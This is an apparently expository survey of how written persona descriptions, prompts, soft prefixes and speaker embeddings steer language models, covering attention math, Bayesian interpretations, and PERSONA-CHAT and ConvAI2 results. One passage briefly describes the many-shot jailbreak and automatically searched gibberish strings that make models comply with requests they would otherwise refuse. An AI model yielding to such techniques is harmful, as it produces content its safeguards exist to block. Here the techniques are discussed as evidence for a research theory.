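# Steering pretrained language models with written descriptions of a speaker or task, compared with learned persona embeddings

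## What it means to steer a language model with a description

A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. Steering one means making it continue the text as a particular person would, or in a way that carries out a particular task. The most direct method is to write a description of the person or task and place it in front of the input. The main alternative is to learn a set of numbers from data and give the model those numbers instead.

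Suppose a model has to answer the question "Where do you live?" as a certain woman in London would, and keep answering as her for the rest of the conversation. If someone asks what country she lives in, the model should say England or the UK, and if someone asks where she lives again an hour later in different words, it should still say London.

Without steering, a model does badly at giving consistent answers about itself. *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016) reports answers from a model trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation. Asked where it lived now, the model said Los Angeles, but asked which city it lived in now, it said Madrid, and asked which country, it said England. It said it was born in Canada and grew up in Texas. It gave its age as 16 or 18 and its college subject as psychology or English literature, depending on how the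 question was worded. *A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) found the same fault in a model trained on film subtitles, which said it was a lawyer and then, when the question was rephrased, a doctor.

### Why the answers conflict

A token is the unit of text that a language model works with, either a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026), gives the example of "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. This is called next-token prediction. The context window is the largest amount of text the model can take into account, which is tens of thousands of tokens or more in current models.

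Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on new and usually much less text. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents something. A model learns one for each token along with its other weights, and a researcher can give it one for each person too.

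Nothing in this procedure refers to a speaker. The Twitter model learned from some 70,000 people at once and gave the most likely reply across all of them, which Li and colleagues call a consensus response. The consensus presumably shifts with the wording, since different people get asked about their city and their country, and in different phrases. Li and colleagues note that "I'm not pregnant" is an excellent consensus answer to "Are you pregnant?", whereas "I'm pregnant" makes sense only from someone who would also say that she is a woman. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but the model chooses each one separately, so its answers can contradict each other. Most current systems choose tokens partly at random, which if anything makes this worse, because the same wording can then produce a different city on each run.

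Limited memory was a second cause. In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) pointed out that the chat models of the time learned to reply from only the most recent part of the dialogue, so an earlier "Los Angeles" might no longer be in the model's input. Long context windows have solved most of this problem, but not all of it. The literature review in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes models as strong at short-term recall but weaker at retaining information over long contexts.

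The problem persists in newer models. In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) questioned eight groups of persona agents, which are language models set up to stand in for human participants in research. Each agent answered ten questions about its basic circumstances, then forty that built on its earlier answers, then the first ten again. Sixty-three people went through the same procedure, and no group of agents matched them overall. Some agents changed basic facts about themselves even though their first answers were still in the context; one changed its birth year from 1999 to 1944.

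An agent that dodges every question never contradicts itself, so in this experiment Kim and colleagues combined the rate of non-contradiction with the share of turns that got a real answer. People scored 0.90 on the combined measure, and the best group of agents scored 0.81. One fine-tuned group, built on the 2025 reinforcement-learning paper just mentioned, had a non-contradiction rate of 0.96 but gave a real answer in only a fifth of its turns, so its combined score was 0.31.

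The three best groups overall used prompts or retrieved stored text, and the two worst were fine-tuned models. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the steering method from the quality of the underlying model, because all five groups that used prompts or retrieval ran on the same recent model, Gemini 3 Flash, and the fine-tuned groups ran on other models.

### Perplexity and hits@1

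Interrogation is expensive, and much of the research relies on cheaper measures. The commonest is perplexity, which expresses how poorly a model predicts a text that somebody really wrote. For a text of n tokens it is

perplexity = P(w₁ … wₙ)^(−1/n)

where P is the probability that the model gave to the whole text, found by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens. Lower is better. One way to read the number, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, explain with a toy language of three colour words, is as the number of options the model is in effect choosing between. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of exactly 3 on any string of colours. A model that has learned to expect red does better on a string that is mostly red, with 1.89 in their example.

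Suppose the true reply from the woman in London is "I live in London", and an unsteered model gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.01. The product is 0.002 and the perplexity is about 4.7. If adding a sentence in front that says the speaker is a Londoner changes only the last probability, to 0.4, the product rises to 0.08 and the perplexity falls to about 1.9.

Three of those four tokens were no easier to predict than before. In a real conversation, the words that depend on who is speaking are probably rarer still, so average perplexity can fall only slightly even when the model predicts those words much better. The fall can also come entirely from better predictions of style, while the facts stay wrong. Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so comparisons are fair only between models that split it the same way.

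Hits@1 is the fraction of cases in which a model, given the conversation so far and a list of candidate replies, ranks the one true reply first. Zhang and colleagues used the true reply and 19 distractors from other conversations, so random guessing scores 0.05. Their conversations came from PERSONA-CHAT, a dataset they made by pairing crowdworkers, giving each a short invented persona, and asking them to get to know each other. ConvAI2, a 2018 competition built on the same data, used both perplexity and hits@1, as *TransferTransfo* (2019) describes.

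One of their ranking models scored 0.318 without the speaker's persona and 0.509 with it, but much of that gain seems to have come from matching words between the persona and the reply. When the researchers had other workers rewrite the personas so that they no longer shared words with the originals, the score with a persona was only 0.354. Neither measure compares one answer with another, so a model can rank the right reply first in most cases and still contradict an earlier answer about where it lives.

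### Ways to specify a speaker or a task

Four broad methods are available, and they differ in what somebody has to provide and in what remains on disk afterwards.

| Method | What someone must supply | What the system stores |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | Sentences that say who the speaker is or what the task is | The sentences |
| Examples | Past messages from the speaker, or worked cases of the task | The examples, as text |
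| Learned numbers | Data to learn from, and access to the inside of the model | A list of numbers for each person, task or trait |
| Changed weights | Training data and the computing power to train | A new copy of the model, or a file of changes to it |

A prompt is text placed before the input that a model is to continue or answer. A persona description uses ordinary sentences to give the speaker's job, tastes, manner or other facts about them. A persona prompt specifies which speaker the model should be, with such a description or just a role name ("You are a nurse"). A task description, or instruction, specifies what the model should do with the input, such as translate it into Hindi. In a commercial chatbot, these usually go into the system prompt, a text that the operator puts before anything the user types. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus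 4 is 1,700 words long.

A description leaves open whatever it doesn't mention. The sample persona that Zhang and colleagues showed their workers is a vegetarian who likes swimming, whose father used to work for Ford, who has a favourite band and who recently started a job in advertising design. The description doesn't include where this person lives, so a model given the persona has to make up an answer to "Where do you live?" and keep its later answers consistent with it.

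Examples can leave out facts that a description would state. A few dozen of the woman's old messages would show her spelling, her jokes and the length of her sentences, which are hard to describe, but she may never have named her city in them. Jurafsky and Martin say that examples mainly convey what the task is and what form the output should take, so even examples with wrong answers can improve results. A model may not draw facts about a speaker from examples any more reliably. Descriptions and examples both change only the context, not the model's weights, so their effect ends when someone removes them.

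Learned numbers come in several forms. A speaker embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) learned from one person's data and fed to the model to represent that person, as Li and colleagues did for their Twitter problem. A soft prompt is a series of vectors used where the prompt's tokens would go. Training sets their values, which need not correspond to any words. An activation direction is a vector that an operator adds to the model's internal activity while it runs, to strengthen some trait. Li and colleagues called their speaker embeddings "persona vectors", but since 2025 researchers have also used that phrase for activation directions.

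Changing the weights takes the most storage, since in its simplest form it requires a full copy of the model for each person. It can also be combined with the other methods. For example, chat models follow written descriptions as well as they do largely because of instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks, each phrased as a written instruction.

### The speaker and the user

"Persona" can refer to either side of a conversation. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the field into role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model, and personalization, where it belongs to the user. For example, a prompt might put the sentence "She is a vegetarian" before the question "Where should I eat tonight?" If the sentence describes the speaker the model is playing, the model should answer as a vegetarian might, but if it describes the user, the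 model should recommend somewhere with good vegetarian food. A written summary of the user is called a user profile, and a single system can have both a user profile and a persona description.

Zhang and colleagues got different results depending on whether they gave their models the speaker's persona or the conversation partner's. Their ranking model scored 0.318 without a persona, 0.509 with its own speaker's and 0.299 with the partner's. They attribute this to the data, in which people mostly talked about themselves. The partner's persona could well be more useful than the speaker's when the model's job is to help someone. So evidence that a description helps a model play a person is weak evidence that it helps the model serve one, and vice versa. Older papers can be confusing on this point because they use "user" for the people whose speech a model imitates, who were users of Twitter.

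### What a chooser has to ask

It matters how much data exists for each person. Li and colleagues kept only Twitter users with at least 60 recorded exchanges in six months, which excludes most people in most applications. Zhang, Rossi and colleagues (2024) describe the same trade-off more generally in their survey, *Personalization of Large Language Models*. Fitting a system to an individual gives the finest-grained result but needs enough data from that person, so they suggest assigning people to groups where data is scarce. What the model already knows also matters. The survey *From Persona to Personalization* (2024) distinguishes demographic types, established characters and individuals known through their own data. "An ancient Greek philosopher" needs few words because the model learned the stereotype in pretraining, for better or worse. Socrates also needs few because the pretraining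 data includes text about him. That data probably contains nothing about the woman in London, so every fact has to come from her or from someone who knows her.

The choice of method depends partly on whether the user can train the model or modify its internal activity. Companies offer many of the strongest models only as a service that takes in text and returns text. Some also sell fine-tuning, but customers generally cannot insert a speaker embedding or add a vector to the internal activity. Their practical options are descriptions and examples, however well a learned embedding or vector might have worked.

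The last consideration is whether anyone has to read the result. To explain why PERSONA-CHAT used written profiles, Zhang and colleagues contrasted them with "hard-to-interpret latent variables", meaning embeddings like those of Li and colleagues. If a description wrongly says that the woman lives in Leeds, she can quickly spot and correct the mistake, but she couldn't find it in an embedding of a thousand numbers. Anyone else who opens the file can also read her details, which may be a reason against using a description. A correct description doesn't guarantee correct answers, so somebody still has to ask the model where it lives, several times and in different words.

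## How text placed before the input changes the model's predictions

A written description changes a model's predictions through attention, the operation that transformers use to combine information from different tokens. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A few lines of algebra show exactly what a prompt adds to attention.

### Attention in one head

A transformer keeps a vector for every token in the text and revises these vectors layer by layer. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, followed by a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Each head works in four steps.

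1. For every token, the head multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices. This gives three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value.
2. To revise one token, the head takes that token's query q and multiplies it with the key k of each token in view (a dot product). The result is a score for each of those tokens.
3. The head takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total. The results are weights that are all positive and sum to 1.
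4. The head's output is the average of the values v, using those weights.

Token j gets the weight exp(q·kⱼ) / Σ exp(q·kᵢ), and the output is the sum of each token's value times its weight. Real models also divide the scores q·kᵢ by a constant, which doesn't matter here. In models that generate text, both sums include only the current token and those before it, a restriction called causal masking.

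Training sets the query, key and value matrices, and the prompt does not change them. The prompt only adds keys and values for later tokens to attend to.

### The prompt's share of the attention

Let P be the sum of the exponentials for the prompt's tokens, and R the sum for all the other tokens in view. Every weight has the same denominator, P + R, so the output splits into two parts:

output = [Σ(prompt) exp(q·kⱼ)vⱼ + Σ(rest) exp(q·kⱼ)vⱼ] / (P + R)

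Now multiply and divide the first sum by P, and the second by R. The first sum divided by P is just what the head would output if the prompt were the only text there, and likewise for the second. Writing λ(q) for P / (P + R), the prompt's share of the attention weight, gives

output = λ(q) × (attention over the prompt) + (1 − λ(q)) × (attention over the rest)

*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) derives this identity for prefix-tuning, which trains extra keys and values directly instead of computing them from words. The algebra is the same for a written prompt.

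In a small example, an attention head attends to four tokens, two from the prompt and two others. Their values are single numbers rather than vectors, with 10 and 2 for the prompt tokens and 0 and 4 for the others. The head's output is how strongly it favours "London" as the next word. The head applies two different queries to these tokens, one when the model is about to name a city and one when it is about to produce a word like "the".

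| | About to name a city | About to produce "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentials for the prompt's tokens | 6 and 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Exponentials for the other tokens | 1 and 1 | 4.5 and 4.5 |
| Prompt's share, λ | 8/10 = 0.8 | 1/10 = 0.1 |
| Attention over the prompt | (6×10 + 2×2)/8 = 8 | (0.5×10 + 0.5×2)/1 = 6 |
| Attention over the rest | 2 | 2 |
| Output | 0.8×8 + 0.2×2 = 6.8 | 0.1×6 + 0.9×2 = 2.4 |

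Without the prompt, the output would be 2 in both cases. The same two prompt tokens raise the output by 4.8 when the speaker's home matters and by 0.4 when it doesn't.

A recurrent network processes one token at a time and carries a running state forward. In the 2016 system of Li and colleagues, the speaker embedding adds a term inside the gates that update this state. The term is the same at every step, whether the next word is "London" or "the". Its effect can still vary with the rest of the state because the gates are nonlinear, but the network has no counterpart to λ that scales the speaker's contribution.

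The difference is smaller for learned prefixes than the algebra suggests. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) found that the distribution of attention across a trained prefix's vectors barely changes between inputs. The prefix therefore shifts the output in nearly the same direction each time, and only the size of the shift varies.

### What changes with many layers

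The identity holds in every head of every layer. Within a single layer, it implies that adding a prompt can't change which of the other tokens gets the most attention, because the prompt multiplies the weight on each of them by the same factor, 1 − λ. In an example from Petrov and colleagues, if "tomato" gives most of its attention to "salad", no prefix in that layer can make it attend more to another input token.

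The restriction is weaker in a model with several layers. After the first layer, the vectors of all the later tokens contain information from the prompt, and the second layer computes its queries, keys and values from those altered vectors. The attention over the rest of the tokens therefore differs from what the model would have computed without the prompt, and the balance between "tomato" and "salad" can change. A description that says the speaker is a nurse can presumably change how the model processes the word "shift" in a later question, rather than only adding nursing-related content to the output.

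The prompt influences the input's internal states but not the reverse, because causal masking prevents the prompt's tokens from attending to anything after them. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves by induction over the layers that the prompt's states depend only on the prompt, however deep the model is. A given prompt therefore amounts to a fixed set of keys and values in each layer, which an operator can compute once and store. The proof fails for models of two or more layers in which every token attends to every other, because the input then changes the prompt's states too.

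### The prompt as evidence about the author

The algebra explains how a description enters the computation, but not why "I live in London" should raise the probability of "London" rather than of something else. The usual explanation is that pretraining rewards models for inferring what sort of person is writing, because text by one person tends to be consistent and the inference helps predict the rest. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that models do learn to make such inferences. On this account, they never observe an author's beliefs or goals, but they can infer properties of the agent likely to have produced the context, and those inferences affect their predictions of what comes next.

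Bayes' rule gives the size of this effect. Suppose 1% of authors are of type A, and a description is 200 times more likely to come before a text by a type A author than before a text by anyone else. The odds in favour of type A are 1 to 99 without the description. Multiplying by 200 gives odds of 200 to 99, which is a probability of 200/299, or about 67%.

The prediction is then a mixture of what each type of author would write:

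P(next word | prompt) = Σ P(next word | author, prompt) × P(author | prompt)

If A would write "London" next with probability 0.9, and everyone else would with probability 0.02, then the probability of "London" is about 3% without the description and 61% with it. More evidence multiplies the odds again, so adding an old message that A is ten times as likely as anyone else to have written would raise A's probability from 67% to 95%. A sentence that is equally likely to appear before anyone's writing leaves the odds unchanged, even if it is true of the speaker.

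*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a theorem, though about worked examples rather than descriptions. For example, given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 ranks "Polish" as the most likely next word. The paper assumes that each pretraining document comes from a hidden "concept", such as the format of a short biography, and that the model has to infer the concept to predict the document. The examples in the prompt are then evidence about which concept applies.

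Such a prompt differs from an ordinary document. After giving someone's nationality, a biography might turn to their occupation, but the prompt moves on to another person's name. Xie and colleagues prove that the model still infers the right concept if each example adds more information about the concept than the unusual transitions between examples take away. The weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one shrinks as exp(n·r), where n is the number of examples and r approaches a negative number. With r at −0.5, ten examples reduce a wrong concept to 0.7% of its original relative weight.

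The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the model fits its pretraining data exactly, that the right concept is among those behind that data, and that the documents come from hidden Markov models, which are much simpler than human writing. Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial data of this kind. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as predicted, and removing the concept structure from the data showed that learning from the prompt depended on it. But larger networks learned better from their prompts than smaller ones even when both predicted the pretraining data equally well, which the theory doesn't explain.

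### Evidence from larger models

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from toy data to large practical models, and tries to explain both prompting and the addition of vectors to a model's activations with the same theory. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, apply a version of the account to chat models in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In their account, this training still leaves a probability distribution over possible Assistants, which the context narrows further.

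Some of the evidence in *The persona selection model* is hard to explain unless a language model treats text as evidence about a character. Researchers trained one model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, saying for example that the United States had 38 states. The names have no direct connection to the number of states, but someone who used them probably lived when there were 38. That result comes from training, and the paper's nearest parallel for prompts is the many-shot jailbreak, in which a user fills the context with examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests until the real one obeys too. Marks and colleagues interpret the examples as overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. They also cite experiments in which system prompts, examples and training data all shifted a trait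 along the same direction in the model's activations, as one would expect if all three were evidence about a character.

Marks and colleagues also report cases that are awkward for the theory. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out internally that it was, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Certain strings of near-gibberish, which researchers found by automated search, make models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse, although such strings don't suggest an obliging character. The proposed explanation for both is that the model is trying to play the character but doing it badly. This may well be right, but a theory that can attribute any mismatch to a bad performance is hard to refute, and Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour the theory covers.

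Two other findings count against the idea that these models are literally Bayesian predictors. A Bayesian predictor would treat its own earlier answers as evidence, like everything else in the context, so it should hardly ever contradict a basic fact it has given about itself. One of Kim and colleagues' agents did this with its birth year. Also, most people use models that have been trained further with human feedback, which are no longer pure predictors of text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) compared such models with the pretrained models they came from and found that the further-trained models had consistently worse perplexity. Retraining them to predict text didn't fully close the gap.

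The Bayesian interpretation seems good at predicting the direction in which a description will shift a model's output but poor at predicting the size of the shift, so a figure like 67% can't be expected to be accurate for a commercial chatbot.

### What prompts and prefixes cannot do

The Bayesian reading also implies that a prompt can't raise the probability of a type of author or task if pretraining set it to zero, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) develop this view formally in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* and conclude that even the best possible prompt can't reach some target tasks, which require changing the weights.

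Petrov and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 by analyzing attention. Every written prompt has an equivalent soft prompt, and every soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, but the reverse doesn't hold. A written prompt therefore can't do anything that a prefix can't, and learned vectors can produce a wider range of outputs than words can. When the researchers gave LLaMA-7B each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary in turn, they got 24,426 different continuations. By varying a single learned vector, they found 46,812 without searching exhaustively.

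In experiments on very small transformers, one model learned to sort digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. Retraining all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, but training only a prefix gave 0%, because the model attended to the smallest digits first and a prefix couldn't reverse that. A second model was trained on four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two) with no indication of which one was wanted, and it chose among them more or less at random. With a trained prefix, it performed any one of the four with at least 90% accuracy.

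With a prefix, a deeper model with the same four skills could even learn a new task, sorting the digits and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But the prefix reached only 1% when the task was to replace each digit with the number of times it occurred, which needs counting. In a further test on the counting task, LoRA, which trains a small change to the weights, reached 92% with the same number of trainable parameters as a prefix that scored 0%, so the prefix did not fail because it had too few.

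A written description should be enough for a model to play most speakers. A model trained on a large part of the internet already has the skills needed to play, for example, a Londoner in advertising, and the description only has to select and combine them. The model would have trouble with a speaker who does something it has never learned to do, though Petrov and colleagues say they don't know how far results from toy models apply to large ones.

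Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) prove, in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, that a prefix on a single attention head can approximate any continuous function on a sphere as closely as one likes. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because the proof uses weights constructed for the purpose rather than learned in training, and the models people use probably can't be steered so freely. The prefix may also have to be extremely long. For nine-dimensional inputs, the smallest case the theorem covers, the length that guarantees a given error grows as the inverse of the error to the power 378, so halving the error multiplies the guaranteed length by a number with more than a hundred digits. This is only an upper bound, so a shorter prefix might do. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) contains both universality results and limits, including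 simple datasets that a one-layer transformer with fixed weights can't memorise through any learned prompt.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a short prompt made of real tokens has less and less effect over a long answer. The attention identity gives the intuition. If all scores were equal, a 50-token description would get 5% of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens and 0.5% in a text of 10,000. Attention heads can slow this decline by scoring the description higher. If its scores were 5 points above the rest, each of its tokens would weigh about 148 times as much as any other token, and the description would still get 43% of the attention at 10,000 tokens. But a model with fixed weights can only raise its scores so far, so the description's share still falls toward zero as the text grows.

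Very long prompts have the opposite problem. Past some threshold length, the prompt outweighs the question so much that the model gives the same answer to any two questions of equal length that end in the same token. Yu and colleagues advise users to keep a prompt's length proportional to the answer's. This advice goes further than their theorems, which prove that each model has a threshold but don't give its value. Chatbots with system prompts of well over a thousand words still give different answers to different short questions, so the threshold must be far above the prompt lengths in ordinary use.

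They also prove that finding the best prompt for a task is NP-hard, so no efficient method can be expected to solve every case. They then bound the number of test examples needed to trust a prompt found by searching. For a 50-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, their formula requires about 430,000 examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the success rate in testing is within ten percentage points of the true one. The number is so large because the guarantee covers every prompt of that length at once, including any that fit the test examples by luck. If someone writes a description before looking at the test examples, a standard statistical bound gives the same guarantee with fewer than 200.

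## Writing a speaker description and giving it to the model

Research on written persona descriptions largely began with PERSONA-CHAT, a dataset Zhang and colleagues published in 2018. Li and colleagues' earlier speaker embeddings improved a model's replies but did not help it get to know the person it was talking to. Zhang and colleagues wanted a chatbot that could do both, so they chose "explicit profile information" over embeddings.

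Crowdworkers created the dataset in three stages. They first wrote 1,155 personas of about five sentences each, with at most 15 words per sentence. Other workers then rewrote every persona in different words, and the software warned them if they reused a content word from the original. For example, a worker could turn "My father worked for Ford" into a sentence about a dad in the car industry. Some rewrites also changed the meaning. "I like basketball" could become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan", which is true of many basketball fans but not all. Finally, pairs of workers chatted for six to eight turns each, playing randomly assigned original personas. The software blocked messages that copied a persona sentence. The chats produced 162,064 utterances in 10,907 conversations.

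The dataset shows how the workers played a part described in five sentences, not how they talk as themselves. Later researchers instead extracted personas from real people's Reddit posts.

### Two ways to supply the persona

Zhang and colleagues gave the persona to reply-writing models in two ways. The simpler was to put the persona's sentences before the conversation and run all the text through a recurrent network. A second network then wrote the reply from the first network's final state.

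The alternative, called a profile memory, stores the persona outside that sequence, as one vector per persona sentence. Each vector is the sum of the sentence's word vectors, with more weight on rare words. Before writing each word of the reply, the model attends to these vectors and uses the result as an extra input, so it weighs whole sentences instead of tokens. Without a persona, the two models are identical and so have the same baseline perplexity.

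| Model | No persona | Original persona | Reworded persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, persona in front | 38.08 | 40.53 | 40.65 |
| Profile memory | 38.08 | 34.54 | 38.21 |

Putting the description in front of the conversation made the recurrent network's predictions worse. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why, but the network compressed the persona and the conversation into one state of fixed size, and the persona came first, so it was the most likely to be lost as the network read more text. The profile memory let the model return to the relevant persona sentence at any point.

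The profile memory's gain disappeared with reworded personas, which again suggests that it came from matching words. Training on reworded personas helped the ranking models. A model trained on the original personas had a hits@1 of 0.302 on reworded ones, which is worse than with no persona. On the originals it scored 0.473, compared with 0.509 for a model trained on reworded personas.

Zhang and colleagues also had crowdworkers chat with the models, for 100 conversations per model, and rate them from 1 to 5. Each worker then saw two personas and guessed which one the chat partner had. For the best model, which ranked existing replies, adding the persona raised the share of correct guesses from 0.59 to 0.81. Random guessing would give 0.5, and the share for human partners was 0.95. But the model's engagingness rating fell from 3.88 to 3.50, a drop of about two and a half standard errors that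 is probably real. Its consistency rating rose from 3.36 to 3.44, which could easily be due to chance.

One possible reason for the fall is that the model with a persona talked about itself too much. A program could infer more about the human partner from the replies of the model without a persona, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that those replies focused more on the partner.

### TransferTransfo and ConvAI2

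The organisers of the ConvAI2 competition collected another 100 personas and about 1,000 conversations, and kept them hidden from the 23 entrants. The AI company Hugging Face won on the automatic measures with the system that *TransferTransfo* describes. The system starts from a 12-layer transformer pretrained on about 7,000 unpublished books.

1. The system joins the speaker's persona sentences, the last three to five utterances and the reply into one sequence.
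2. Each token's input vector is the sum of three embeddings, for the word, its position and its source. The source embedding marks the token as part of the persona, the first speaker's words or the second speaker's. Books have no such parts, so the model learns these markers during fine-tuning.
3. All persona sentences use the same position embeddings, which makes their order irrelevant.
4. Fine-tuning minimises two losses together. The language-modelling loss is the negative log probability of the correct next tokens. For the classification loss, the model scores the true reply and a few random ones, and the loss is the negative log of the probability it gives to the true one. The total is twice the language-modelling loss plus the classification loss.
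5. To answer, the system generates several candidates, filters out phrases copied from the persona (the rules forbade copying), and ranks the rest by a mixture of their probability and their classification score. More weight on the classification score keeps replies closer to the persona but makes them less varied.

On the hidden test set, this system reached a perplexity of 16.28 and a hits@1 of 80.7%, compared with 29.8 and 55.2% for the best baseline. Putting the persona before the conversation now worked. In a transformer, every token of the reply can attend directly to every token of the persona, so the model doesn't have to compress the persona into a single state.

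These figures don't show how much the description helped, because the baselines had the persona too. The Hugging Face system differed from them in its architecture, pretraining and second loss. *TransferTransfo* also suggests that the perplexity is low partly because conversations open with stock greetings and the model can copy from the persona.

Removing the description and changing nothing else isolates its effect. Zhou, Li and Li (2021), in *Learning to Predict Persona Information for Dialogue Personalization without Explicit Persona Description*, fine-tuned the same pretrained model with and without the persona text. Without it, perplexity rose from 17.78 to 19.87 and hits@1 fell from 80.1% to 67.3%. A profile memory network in the same comparison had a perplexity of 36.11 with the persona text. Using the pretrained transformer instead of the memory network therefore lowered perplexity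 by about 18 points, while adding the description to the transformer lowered it by about 2.

A user would notice a bigger difference than those 2 points suggest. Zhou and colleagues also used a classifier to compare each reply with each persona sentence, adding 1 if they agreed and subtracting 1 if they conflicted. The average total was 0.32 with the persona and 0.04 without. Human raters preferred the model with the persona on every measure, this time including engagingness, which rose from 3.13 to 3.47.

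A version trained to infer the persona from the conversation so far, with no written persona at test time, had a slightly better perplexity still, 17.31. Much of the information in the persona sentences can apparently be recovered from the speaker's earlier turns, though this doesn't help with the first question.

Lost in Conversation won the ConvAI2 grand prize instead of Hugging Face because human ratings decided it. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) reports that workers rated Hugging Face's system 2.68 out of 4 for engagingness, Lost in Conversation 3.11 and human partners 3.48. When the organisers reread the conversations, they noticed that the Hugging Face system asked too many questions. It began a reply with a question word 107 times over 100 conversations, compared with 12 times for humans.

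The workers identified the Hugging Face system's persona 98% of the time, compared with 96% for a human's. One entrant scored 93% on this test but only 1.6 for engagingness. Dinan and colleagues often saw models repeat persona sentences almost word for word, which makes the persona easy to detect but the conversation dull. Even the best entrants contradicted themselves within a few turns, for example by claiming to work as a snowboard instructor and then for a food company. A third automatic measure, word overlap between the model's reply and the real one, was close to useless, since a program that always answered "i am you to do and your is like" beat every entrant on it.

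### All the sentences or only the relevant ones

Someone writing a description has to decide how much of it to show the model at each turn. Most replies in PERSONA-CHAT draw on at most one persona sentence, so the others could distract the model.

*Like hiking?* (Majumder, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2020) describes COMPAC, a system that gives GPT-2 at most one persona sentence for each reply. A small network scores every sentence against the conversation, the system samples one based on the scores, and GPT-2 writes a reply from that sentence followed by the conversation. The dataset doesn't record which sentence each reply was based on, so during training a second network infers it using the true reply, and the scoring network learns to match those inferences.

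GPT-2 had a perplexity of 21.46 when given all the persona sentences joined together. COMPAC, which uses GPT-2 but selects at most one sentence for each reply, had a perplexity of 19.56. The difference grew when Majumder and colleagues added commonsense implications, such as that someone who loves surfing is adventurous and wants to go to the beach. A separate model generated 45 of these for each persona sentence. With them, COMPAC's perplexity fell to 16.21, while GPT-2's fell only to 21.12. COMPAC selected no sentence for 44% of replies.

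However, COMPAC often selected the wrong sentence. From the conversation alone, it picked the correct original sentence 25.5% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guessing. With the implications added, it was right 37.9% of the time. The network that was given the true reply scored 79.3% without the implications and 96.4% with them, but a working chatbot doesn't have the reply yet. Majumder and colleagues report that perplexity was better with this network than without it, so the perplexity figures may overstate the benefit in live use. The human judgements are better evidence because they concern replies the system generated. Judges found COMPAC with implications more engaging than GPT-2 with the joined persona in 90.5% of pairs.

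The same paper shows why text is convenient. Changing one fact in a persona, such as a favourite colour from red to green, required no retraining, and the new fact appeared in the reply in 86% of cases.

Selection has become more important with large language models because they tend to use too much of the description, whereas the recurrent network of 2018 made poor use of it. In *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation*, Shin, Lee and Lim (2026) tested Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-chat and GPT-4.1 on PERSONA-CHAT. They varied how many persona sentences the models received and measured how much irrelevant or excessive persona material appeared in the replies.

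When the other speaker raised a topic that no persona sentence covered, the average overuse score was 0.598 with no persona, 0.822 with one irrelevant sentence and 0.898 with the whole persona. Models with no persona had nothing to overuse, so their score suggests that the measure is crude and only the differences mean much. When some sentences did fit the topic, the score was 0.753 with only those sentences and 0.859 with the whole persona. In one example, someone asked the model about knitting, its favourite hobby, and it also mentioned its tattoo. Shin and colleagues suspect that training teaches models to satisfy every condition in the prompt, so they treat "I have a tattoo" as an instruction to mention the tattoo.

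*When Harry Meets Superman* (2025) found something similar with biographies. In their dialogues, models without special training reused rare words from the speaker's biography at a rate of 40.69%, compared with 5.18% after fine-tuning on persona-based dialogues and 5.84% in the reference dialogues.

Standard consistency measures do not reveal this problem. Shin and colleagues found that a classifier-based score like Zhou's was highest when models were given the whole persona, even if none of it was relevant to what the other speaker had just said. Their proposed replacement compares the topics of the two utterances, but its correlation with human judgements of appropriateness was only 0.093. It also penalises speakers for changing the subject, as people do.

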